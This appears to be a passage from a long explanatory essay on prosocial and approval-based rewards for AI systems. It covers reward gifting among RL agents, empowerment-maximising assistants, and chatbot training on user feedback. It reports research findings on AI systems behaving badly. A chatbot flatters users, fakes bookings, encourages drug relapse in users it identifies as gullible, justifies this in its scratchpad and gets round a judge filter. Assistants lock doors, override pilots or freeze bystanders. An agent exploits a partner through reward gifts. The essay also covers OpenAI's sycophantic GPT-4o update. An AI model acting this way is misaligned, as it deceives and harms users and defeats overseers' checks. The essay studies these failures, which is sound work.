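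Jaques and colleagues suggested a change that would distinguish blocking the corridor from sending an honest signal. An agent could simulate how its actions affect another agent's value function, which estimates the reward that agent can expect from now on. Blocking the corridor lowers B's expected reward, while an honest signal raises it. But an agent that could add reward directly to B's learning signal would also raise B's expected reward, without helping B find any apples.

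### Sending reward to another agent

In 2020 Lupu and Precup introduced gifting, which gives each agent an extra action that sends reward to another. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes gifting as a bounded, targeted form of social influence. It is the closest thing in these simulations to stimulating another's brain, because the gift is added to the reward the recipient is learning to increase.

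When one agent gives reward to another, it matters whether the gift is deducted from the giver's own reward. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) uses two versions, one in which the giver loses as much as it gives and one in which it draws on a fixed budget for each episode. Chelărescu reports that Lupu and Precup got their best results when the giver lost what it gave. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) builds on the same rule, with each agent sharing out its own reward so that the group's total stays constant. A gift deducted from the giver's reward is much like a payment, and an agent has less reason to give it in large amounts.

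Gifts can help agents take risks together. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) reports on a game where agents can hunt together or forage alone. Without gifting, agents often learned to forage. When they could give gifts, they did so early in training, which made hunting less risky, and they learned to hunt. According to the paper, gifting can also create new stable outcomes in which one agent's behaviour depends on continuing to receive gifts.

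Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave agents a more deliberate way to influence others through rewards. A simple gift action is hard to learn to use well, because a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many rounds of learning. Their agent instead works out how a reward would change the recipient's next learning update, and how the changed behaviour would affect the agent's own score in the game. It then adjusts the rewards it gives to raise that score.

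They tested it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players who cooperate lose 1 point each and two who defect lose 2 each. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting therefore saves a player 1 point whatever the other does, so a bonus of slightly more than 1 point for cooperating makes cooperation the better choice. Two of these agents gave each other bonuses for cooperating and lost 2 points in total, the best joint result.

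When Yang and colleagues paired an agent that could send rewards with an ordinary learner that could not, the agent rewarded the learner for cooperating and then defected. Together they lost about 3 points, nearly all of them the learner's. A bonus of 1.5, for example, would reduce the loss in the learner's reward signal to 1.5. That is less than the 2 it would lose if both defected, even though its score in the game itself would be worse. The agent lost nothing by giving the bonus, because Yang and colleagues had set the penalty for giving rewards to zero in this game.

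That agent had no reward for anyone else's good, so it was not gaming a prosocial reward. Nobody designed it to exploit its partner; it learned to do so because this raised its own score.

The same question applies to one of the paper's successes. In Cleanup, pairs of these agents came close to the best possible group score. One cleaned the river, while the other collected almost all the apples and sent it rewards, at a penalty of one ten-thousandth of their size. The cleaner did well if those rewards count as wages, but it worked for almost nothing if they are more like the current delivered to the brain of Olds's rat. In a simulation, the answer depends on whether one decides to count the rewards it was sent or only those it earned from apples.

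*PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) put a deliberately hostile agent among simulated robots playing the Escape Room game. In this game, a robot earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if others pull a lever, and they lose 1 point each for doing so. The hostile robot sent its companions a constant reward of 50, more than they could earn otherwise. They sometimes completed the task during the first 1,800 or so episodes, while they were still exploring, and then their success rate collapsed. Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that the fake reward outweighed every other reward, so the robots no longer had any reason to change what they did. The rules may also have contributed, because an episode ends when a robot leaves, which gives a robot receiving 50 at every step a reason to put off leaving.

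A second robot in the same study sent rewards to others but ignored any it received. It consistently got the highest score, and in Escape Room with two robots, the team solved the task in 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000. Ignoring rewards helped the group there because a robot had to walk through the door. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the robot's gain did not lead to the best joint result.

As defences, Nikkhoo and colleagues propose that robots keep exploring regardless of what others send them, or that a central unit oversee the exchange of rewards. Yang and colleagues, whose agents cannot turn a reward down, suggest letting recipients decide which rewards to accept based on how the sender behaves. That would require the recipient to judge a reward by something other than its size. The learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have had no reason to refuse its bonus, because the bonus raised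 the only number it was trying to increase.

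## Assistants rewarded for widening another's options

An assistant can earn reward for how much a person is able to do and leave her to decide what to do, instead of sending her rewards or trying to influence her. It gains nothing by making her smile, and it would lose reward by drugging her into a stupor, because she could then do very little.

### Empowerment in bits

The usual measure of how much someone can do is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They wanted one measure that would suit any creature or machine, so that designers would not have to invent and adjust a new goal for each. In a companion paper they observed that a bacterium in a sugary spot lives longer and can reach more places, and that a person with more money has more options.

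Communication engineers rate a channel, such as a telephone line, by its capacity, the most information it can carry. Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's actions as the signal sent and what the agent later senses as the message received. Later authors often use the future state of the world instead, because an agent can easily control its own senses. For example, Jacob Cannell, an author on AI and neuroscience, writes in his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an agent in a world made of text could get close to the maximum capacity with a command that echoes whatever it types.

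In symbols, the empowerment of an agent in state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the action, S′ is the state that follows, and the maximum runs over all the ways of choosing among the actions. The mutual information I is a difference between two terms:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about something, measured in bits. The first term is large when many different states may follow. The second term, which is subtracted, is the uncertainty that remains once you know the agent's action. Suppose a woman can pull either of two levers, and each sends her to one of sixteen rooms at random. The first term is 4 bits. The second is also 4 bits because her choice of lever doesn't affect where she lands, so her empowerment is zero.

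If each action has only one possible outcome, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Belikov gives the example of an agent in the central cell of a grid, which can move up, down, left or right, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it was, an agent in a corner can end up in only three cells, and its empowerment is about 1.58 bits. To calculate empowerment over several steps, one counts the states that sequences of actions can lead to.

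Researchers often skip the maximization and calculate empowerment from the actions a person actually takes. This quantity, called effective empowerment, is never greater than full empowerment. A woman who goes to the same café every morning because she loves it has an effective empowerment of zero at that moment, and so does a prisoner who can only go to the canteen. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment would therefore get more reward if the woman were less sure of what she wanted.

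### Helping without guessing the goal

Most methods of assistance start by inferring a person's goal. That requires a model of how people behave, and if the model is wrong, the assistant may help with the wrong thing. In *AvE* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed getting round this by adding a measure of the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward. In one of their illustrations, a robot works out that opening two particular doors would increase a person's empowerment, without having to guess which door she wants.

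Empowerment takes a lot of computation to calculate, so Du and colleagues used a quantity inspired by it that takes less. They believed they were the first to make the idea work with real people. Their assistant could not outperform one that already knew the person's goal, but they considered it a step towards assistants that can help in many situations, including those where goals are hard to infer.

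In a 2022 paper, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques simplified the measure further. Their assistant maximised the number of choices open to another agent, the leader, and could estimate that number from the leader's states alone. According to *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, the assistant opened a door for the leader in a simple grid world and moved out of its way in a tunnel, without any information about the leader's reward. In a game of tag, it protected the leader better than an assistant trained by direct supervision.

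The result in the tunnel depended on how far ahead the assistant planned. With a short horizon, it blocked the leader's path because the tunnel seemed to offer few options and it could not foresee the high reward at the end. To protect the leader's options, this assistant overrode the leader's choice without knowing the leader's goal.

Vivek Myers and colleagues extended the approach to more complex settings in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). They rewarded the assistant when the person's actions had a large effect on what happened later, whereas the influence reward depends on the assistant's own effect.

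*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) also applies the idea to language models. It uses only existing records of human work to train an assistant to write the predictable parts of a text and leave the rest to the person. At each point, the method finds the longest continuation whose probability under a language model is above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the model gives the next four words of a program probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the first three words together have a probability of about 0.65, and all four about 0.19. The assistant therefore writes three words and stops.

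A continuation with a probability of 0.65 carries about 0.6 bits of information. The programmer therefore gives up little control by letting the assistant type it, and she can spend her time on design decisions. Under certain assumptions, the method approximates an upper bound on the empowerment of the text it completes. But it uses a language model to estimate predictability, so "predictable" means what programmers usually write at that point. If she meant to write something unusual there, the assistant would already have typed the usual version.

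*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores language-model assistants on how well they support human agency. In one group of tests, a simulated user, typically a student, asks for help with a question and wants guidance without the answer. An assistant scores highly if it explains what the student needs to know and gives useful support without giving the answer away. The paper relates this to empowerment and to "power", which Turner and colleagues defined as the ability to achieve many different goals. The score is based on the assistant's text and doesn't measure what students can do, so an assistant could learn to withhold answers in the right style without any student learning more.

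### The case for empowerment as a proxy

Cannell makes the boldest claim for the measure, arguing that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". Most long-term goals require the same things along the way, such as health, knowledge, money and staying alive. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence and usually see it as a danger, because it suggests that machines with almost any goal will seek power. Cannell points out that it applies to people too, so an AI that does not know what someone will want in thirty years can still give her what she will need to get it.

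Cannell puts this mathematically. Suppose an AI plans to maximise the discounted sum of either a person's power or what she values. As the discount factor approaches 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present, the best plan for her power approaches the best plan for what she values. He concludes that empowerment is the proxy least likely to diverge from what people value.

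The argument has some force against the failures of Hibbard's machine. If a machine alters a person to be content with anything, she scores very well on satisfaction. But she scores badly on effective empowerment if she no longer bothers to do anything, and badly on the full measure as well if she can no longer do much, while a dead person scores zero on both.

One commenter on the essay doubted that a machine would learn a concept of empowerment robust enough for the job. He had no idea, for example, how someone might spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. He suspected that a machine would learn its concept from everyday examples of people helping people, which give little guidance about strange futures. He also worried that training might not produce a machine that wanted to empower people, and doubted that such a machine would be good for them.

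### A door that opens one way

An invented example shows the difficulty. A woman can reach sixteen states, four of them behind a door that opens only one way. Those four might be life in another country, or life as a parent. While she stands outside with the door unlocked, she has log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If she goes through, she can reach only those four states and has 2 bits from then on. If the assistant locks the door, she keeps the other twelve states, or about 3.58 bits.

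The assistant therefore earns more by locking the door than by letting her use it. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, her going through today is worth about 200 to the assistant, and locking the door is worth about 358. On these figures, an assistant that cannot see her coming earns more by locking the door for good, even before she has made up her mind, as soon as the chance that she will go through exceeds about one in 380 a day.

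Under this reward, the assistant earns more by deceiving her than by locking the door, and it earns least by respecting her choice. It could leave the door open and keep her from using it by telling her that the country is dangerous or that she would make a bad parent. She would then have 4 bits for ever, which is worth 400, because the formula counts the states she could reach if she tried, whatever she believes about them.

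One defence of paternalism is that interference can protect a person's own later freedom. Empowerment applies this reasoning to every choice. It treats a slavery contract, a marriage and a one-way ticket the same if they close off the same number of states. She may care only about the four states behind the door, but the reward does not depend on which states she cares about.

Options also differ in how much they matter, which empowerment doesn't measure. A woman confined to a room with ten light switches, and with time to set each of them, can bring about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different states, which gives her 10 bits of empowerment. A woman who can spend the evening at any of 500 places in her town has about 9 bits. A designer can exclude the switches by choosing which features of the world count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* does this with a "sensor" that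 picks out the features an agent tries to control. But to choose the features well for a particular person, the designer has to know what she cares about, and empowerment was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

Several of Cannell's commenters raised versions of the same objection. An AI that empowered people in his sense would have them save money and never spend it, and might alter them to want this too. It would disapprove of a tourist who boards a submarine and of a protester who has herself tied to a tree, since both give up freedom for a while to do something they value. One commenter pointed to an experiment in *AvE*, in which an assistant helped people land a spacecraft in a video game. When Du and colleagues gave human empowerment too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can go to more places than one on the ground.

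Cannell replied that the game was too short to be a fair test. A real craft that hovered would run out of fuel and crash, so an assistant that planned further ahead would land. The same reply covers the blocked tunnel, where a longer horizon did fix the problem, and many commitments such as a medical degree, which narrows a student's options for years and widens them afterwards. The reply doesn't cover a door that permanently leaves someone with fewer options, because looking further ahead only adds to the loss.

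He also conceded part of the objection, which explains the "almost" in his title. He wrote that empowerment stands in only for the long-term part of what people value. For the short term, he wanted the AI to learn what people want and let them spend accordingly, with a discount rate like their own. The commenter who had brought up the spacecraft replied that it is hard to say where the long term should begin. If the cutoff is too near, the AI hovers, and if it is too far, the AI never lets anyone spend anything.

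The sharpest disagreement concerned someone who decides, after centuries of good life, that she wants to die. Cannell accepted that an AI devoted solely to her empowerment would never want her to give up, and argued that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide. Many people would agree with him, because suicidal wishes often come from suffering that help can relieve. But an AI with this reward would act the same way in the submarine case, where no such reason applies. To tell the cases apart, an assistant needs to know why a person wants to do something, and empowerment was supposed to make that kind of question unnecessary.

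### The person the assistant does not serve

The assistant at the one-way door harms its own user, but an assistant can also harm other people while widening its user's options exactly as its designers intended. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied the effect on bystanders, people who share the space but never agreed to have the assistant there. They give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that her team can no longer find one.

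They define the harm by comparison. Each person's empowerment adds up over a run, with later steps counting for less. Let J_B be the bystander's total under the trained assistant, and J_B(ref) his total under a reference assistant in the same place with the same people. Bystander disempowerment is the difference:

D_B = J_B(ref) − J_B

If D_B is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered him. In the experiments, the reference was an assistant that acted at random.

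Yang and colleagues then prove a theorem about when this happens. Some actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference does, and the resulting losses to the bystander outweigh anything he gains from the rest of its behaviour, he ends up with less empowerment overall. The proof adds up the losses and subtracts the gains. It doesn't show how often training produces such an assistant, which is what the experiments test.

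They took place on a grid of five cells by five, with walls and with boxes that blocked the way. The simulated user and bystander each walked towards a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them arrived. The assistant could move boxes. In half the tests it earned reward for the user's empowerment, and in the other half it inferred the user's goal and earned reward for helping the user reach it. The bystander's empowerment never entered its reward. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and counted those in which the bystander lost out:

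| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two rewards did about equally badly when the assistant was weak, and the small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. The empowerment reward did much better when the assistant could do more. When it could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, the assistant that pursued the user's goal disempowered him in 96 of the 100 layouts. In one layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, it repeatedly froze him when he tried to move while the user was nearby.

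They suggest that this assistant froze the bystander because it treated his movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant had less to gain by stopping him, because its calculation already assumed that he would wander at random. An assistant that clears boxes to give its user more room may also unintentionally give the bystander more room, which would favour empowerment on this measure.

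The bystander lost out in other ways too. Under the empowerment reward, but not the other, an assistant that could only push boxes shoved some towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have freed him but left the box where it was because the user's goal never appeared there.

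These percentages apply to a particular kind of layout. The program that generated the layouts started the user where boxes could trap her and placed the other boxes away from the bystander's route. The count also includes every layout in which the bystander lost anything, however little. The simulated people followed fixed rules, whereas a real bystander who kept finding his way blocked might complain or resist.

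Yang and colleagues estimated a person's empowerment by simulating three steps ahead many times, with everyone else moving at random, and recording where she ended up. This method has a gap that matters for the one-way door. An assistant that locked a door only when she reached for the handle would behave very differently from one that moved at random, so the estimate could keep counting the door as an option long after she had lost any chance of using it.

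The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. The assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When the reward was the equally weighted sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest.

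The user reached her goal significantly less often than with an assistant that served only her, while the bystander reached his more often. Yang and colleagues note that the mathematics does not determine whose options should count for more. They add that the method becomes harder to apply with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

### Agents that widen their own options

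*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* studies groups in which each agent pursues its own empowerment. In the simplest experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums. Each agent drives the motor at one pendulum's hinge and tries to keep as much control as possible over that pendulum's angle.

If one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the other back through the tendon. If the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could be upright together, but each agent then generally had less empowerment than a stronger agent gets by dominating a weaker one. The paper calls the unequal outcome a dominance hierarchy, and it arose although neither agent had any goal concerning the other.

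When the right-hand agent worked to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand pendulum got upright with a much wider range of motors, including some too weak to lift it unaided. The same paper also describes a simulated flock of 100 agents, in which 99 worked to increase the empowerment of one leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved against the direction of the flock. The others lined up with one another and lost their freedom to choose a direction.

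Cannell expects that a machine built to empower people would first empower itself, since more power would let it do more for them. He concedes that for some time nobody could easily tell it from a selfish machine by its words or actions. During that time, people would depend on a stronger agent that was increasing its own control, as the weaker pendulum does. He proposes training such machines in closed simulations first, to see whether their behaviour diverges before it affects anyone.

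## Chatbots trained on simulated users' approval

A user's thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is an external reward, which the company that runs the chatbot may use to train it. Such training still tests the idea behind prosocial rewards, because it rewards a system for a sign that someone else is satisfied. As with the home robot's count of smiles, the training algorithm responds only to the sign. Unlike most agents in the earlier simulations, a chatbot can also flatter people and lie to them.

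### Bots rewarded for laughter

Natasha Jaques, who introduced the influence reward, also worked on an early attempt to reward chatbots for pleasing people. She and her colleagues wanted an agent "intrinsically motivated to produce positive reactions" in the person it talked to (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*). Their software calculated most of the reward from what the person typed, giving more for positive sentiment, more words, and laughter, measured by counting each "ha". The bot also got a small reward for asking questions.

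The bots learned from a fixed record of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier chatbots. One bot, free to choose any words, asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum length, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Jaques and colleagues then penalised other bots for straying from ordinary language, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures influence. These bots wrote realistic sentences and became cheerful, polite and supportive. They got more positive reactions than the language model they started from, but people did not rate their conversation any higher.

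A follow-up by Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, used about three times as much data and chose its signals more carefully. It compared 30 possible signals with users' votes on individual answers and trained only on those that went with upvotes. Eighty online workers then talked to the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The two bots with the language penalty drew more laughter and positive sentiment than the original model, but their total ratings were 12.18 and 11.30, against its 16.03. They also repeated themselves more, and Jaques and colleagues suspect that they had settled on a narrow range of conversations that earned high rewards in the limited data.

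These bots gamed their reward only mildly. Their partners reacted more warmly, but the conversations became duller. The bots were too weak to understand what their partners wanted, let alone persuade them to do anything.

### Four kinds of conversation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how training on users' approval might affect a chatbot. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already been through safety training, with other language models playing the users. Companies have reasons to train more capable chatbots on their users' approval, since clicks are free, satisfied users come back, and feedback can help a chatbot adapt to each person.

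The researchers trained the chatbot in rounds. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written 128,000 opening situations for conversations. In each round, the chatbot answered a batch of these, and a model playing the user rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes answers like the thumbs-up ones more likely and answers like the thumbs-down ones less likely. The updated chatbot started the next round, and training continued until ratings stopped rising.

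They ran this in four settings, at first assuming that every user would reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | What users rated highly | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as going back to a drug | Almost never gave it | Encouraged the wish and left out the consequences |
| Booking | Not hearing that a booking had failed | Seldom hid the failure | Claimed success, discouraged the trip, or carried on as if nothing had failed |
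| Advice on risky acts | Later conversation, if they had taken the risk and enjoyed it | Sometimes encouraged the risk | Made users much more likely to take it |
| Politics | Agreement | Already agreed often | Agreed with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. The researchers had not expected this, because the method finds new behaviour only through small random variations in the chatbot's answers, with training favouring the better-rated ones. But when a slightly more indulgent answer is rated higher in one round, it becomes the starting point for the next.

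The conference version of the paper, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), gives an example from each setting. A chef who had survived a heroin overdose was nervous about a food critic's visit, and the chatbot told him that a small hit was a great idea. It told a transplant patient who wanted to skip the medicine protecting his new organ that one missed dose would probably not matter. When a user asked whether politics sometimes needs violence, it praised Stalin. These are cases of sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them at the expense of the truth or their interests. In the transplant case, the chatbot could also get higher ratings if the patient skipped the dose, because users who took the risk came back happy.

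The booking setting most resembles the example of the home robot that hides a letter. The booking system always failed, and only the chatbot could see the error message. The chatbot told a couple planning an anniversary dinner that they had a table at a rooftop restaurant, and they gave their rating before they could find out that there was no reservation.

Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, and distinguish it from feedback tampering, which changes users' preferences or values more deeply and lastingly. Hibbard's machine, which would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, is a case of tampering. The chatbot mostly worked with the wishes users already had.

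### Targeting two users in a hundred

Because not everyone who tells a chatbot about an addiction wants encouragement, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rated a harmful answer highly, while the others preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, which represented what a chatbot might remember from earlier conversations. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

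Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes and to behave properly with everyone else. It treated gameable users about as badly when they were rare as when they were common.

Some invented ratings show why. Suppose gameable users rate a harmful answer 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 7.92, and giving everyone harmful answers earns 2.14. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives harmful answers only to gameable users earns 8.02. A company watching its average rating would hardly notice the gain of 0.1 over sound advice for everyone, but training can still find it. In a forum post about the paper, the researchers argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share, much as a language model can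 learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training text.

The notes about gullibility might seem to make this too easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half the users gameable:

- **Favourite colour.** Gameable users liked red, and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit the first group faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because a warning that someone is gullible had made it more careful.
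- **Clear hints in the opening message.** Without any notes, the chatbot again learned faster than before.
- **Faint hints in the opening message.** The chatbot struggled to tell users apart after one message, but managed easily after two.
- **No difference at the start.** Both groups opened with identical messages, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal who was gameable. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

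In the last test, many people who wanted sound advice got harmful answers by mistake. Under the invented ratings above, a chatbot that cannot tell whether a user is gameable gets a higher expected rating from a harmful answer whenever the chance that the user is gameable exceeds about 55%. If gameable users were rare, it would need stronger evidence that a user was gameable before giving a harmful answer. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the error rates to depend on the mix of users.

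Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original, because nothing in the tests resembled a gameable user. A reader of the forum post asked whether the tests would reveal the harm if they included such cues, and someone guessed in reply that they would, with little extra effort. This would help only if a company knew which cues to include, and it might never think to test for favourite colours.

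### Reasons that fit the reward

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Williams and colleagues tested whether this would stop one of the therapy chatbots, trained with 10% gameable users, from giving harmful advice. They gave it a private scratchpad, which they had not used during training, but it almost never reasoned its way out of the harmful advice.

In one comparison, a restaurant owner has been off methamphetamine for three days and is too tired to work. If the notes describe him as willing to think about his family, the chatbot lists the dangers of relapse in its scratchpad and suggests exercise or meditation. If they describe him as dependent on his therapist, it concludes in its scratchpad that he needs the drug to keep his job, then tells him to take some.

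The scratchpad reasoning nearly always justified the harmful answer as good for the user. The researchers tried to rule out this justification with a case in which thousands of doctors were certain that the man would die if he took the drug. Nineteen of the twenty answers still recommended it. The reasoning in one scratchpad was that the doctors were wrong. Another reversed the facts, so that the doctors were certain he would die without the drug. Scratchpads rarely described exploiting the user as the aim.

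Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. It resembles paternalism in that the chatbot deceives people and writes that this is for their benefit. But a paternalist interferes because he believes it will help. Here, the rewards had determined the advice, and the chatbot still said it was for the man's good even when the notes contradicted this.

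There is reason to be cautious about the scratchpads. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, and the prompt told the chatbot to keep asking why it had each goal, because less insistent prompts produced only vague claims about helping. Using a scratchpad also changed the chatbot's behaviour in the booking setting, where it stopped inventing bookings but still did not mention the error. Even so, a supervisor who skimmed such scratchpads for bad intentions would usually find expressions of concern for the user.

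### Two attempts at prevention

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using published sets of good and bad answers. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It still improved the therapy chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

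They then used the language model GPT-4o-mini as a judge to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. Some versions of the judge used a general instruction, one used a list of written principles, and another scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. In another version, the rejected conversations became examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and filtering failed in two ways.

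In therapy talk and politics, the judge caught and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to produce them anyway. By the end of training in therapy talk, the judge was rejecting almost everything the chatbot wrote. The forum post attributes this to differences among the answers the judge accepted. Suppose a user wants to gamble, and the judge accepts a firm no, a sympathetic no, and a remark that it is his decision. If he rates each of these higher than the one before, the chatbot learns that more encouraging answers get higher ratings, and it can go on to give answers more encouraging than any it was allowed to train on.

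The judge missed much of the harm in conversations about booking and risky acts. It could see the failed booking and had been instructed to count hiding an error from the user as deception. It stopped the chatbot from learning to claim false successes, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of booking. When one traveller mentioned a worry about the monkeys at temples in Bali, the chatbot, after filtered training, planned in its scratchpad to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. Travellers would discover a false success when they arrived without a ticket, but they may never find out that the booking system had failed if they decide to stay at home.

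These results suggest using the judge on finished answers as well as on training data. It would block most harmful answers in therapy talk and politics, but it would help less in the other two settings, where it has trouble detecting what is wrong.

### Simulated users and small models

The most obvious objection is that no real person took part. The researchers told the models playing gameable users what to like, for example that they "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment therefore shows what training does if some people would reward such an answer, but not how many would.

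Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, and that some people plausibly do give such ratings, because some like to hear that they are right, some rate an answer before its effects appear, and many cannot see what the chatbot has done. This reply is convincing for therapy talk, where they varied the share of gameable users. They did not vary it for advice on risky acts, and they concede that this setting is unrealistic because the harmful act reliably led to higher ratings later. The booking setting is also unrealistic, because the system failed every time, but it does not depend on a gullible minority, since none of the users could see the error. However, real customers would discover the lie within days, and a company that trained on later complaints as well as immediate ratings would penalise it.

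Real users also give feedback less often than simulated users, who rate everything. Jaques and colleagues found that people voted too rarely to give the bots a good training signal, even when instructed to vote. Having millions of users could make up for this, but vulnerable users might click less often than others, or less consistently than simulated users.

Running the experiment on real people would be expensive and hard to defend ethically. Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. They expect users to be easier to game than paid evaluators, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the particular evaluator judging it. Evidence from real users came in 2025, with OpenAI's update to GPT-4o.

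The model was also small, even for 2024. Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters compared with Llama's eight billion, and harmful behaviour rose sharply in those too. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Their own attempts at conversations of up to ten turns did not confirm this, because training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase. A much more capable model might recognise vulnerable users more easily. It might also refuse so consistently at the start that there would be few indulgent answers for training to reinforce, although the filtering results suggest that training can build on small differences between harmless answers.

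Users can also exploit this kind of training. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that people who can only rate a model's answers can use a small amount of malicious feedback to make it spread false information to other users. Williams and colleagues had already listed malicious users among the sources of bad feedback, and had warned that someone might train a chatbot, even unintentionally, to behave harmfully only towards people with a profile like their own.

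## The GPT-4o update and companion chatbots in use

Language models played the users in those simulations. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.

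### The April 2025 update

OpenAI announced the withdrawal in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The updated model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

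OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

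Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings score them 5 and 8. Let w be the primary signal's share of the total reward. The honest answer earns 8w + 5(1 − w) and the flattering one earns 6w + 8(1 − w), so the flattering answer earns more when w is below 0.6. If w starts at 0.8 and each of three changes lowers it by 0.1, the honest answer still earns more after any one change. All three together lower w to 0.5, and training then favours flattery.

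Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

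The A/B test could not have caught this problem reliably, because it measured the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had been trained to increase. A good result showed that the training had raised those ratings. The testers' unease was the only warning that did not depend on users' approval.

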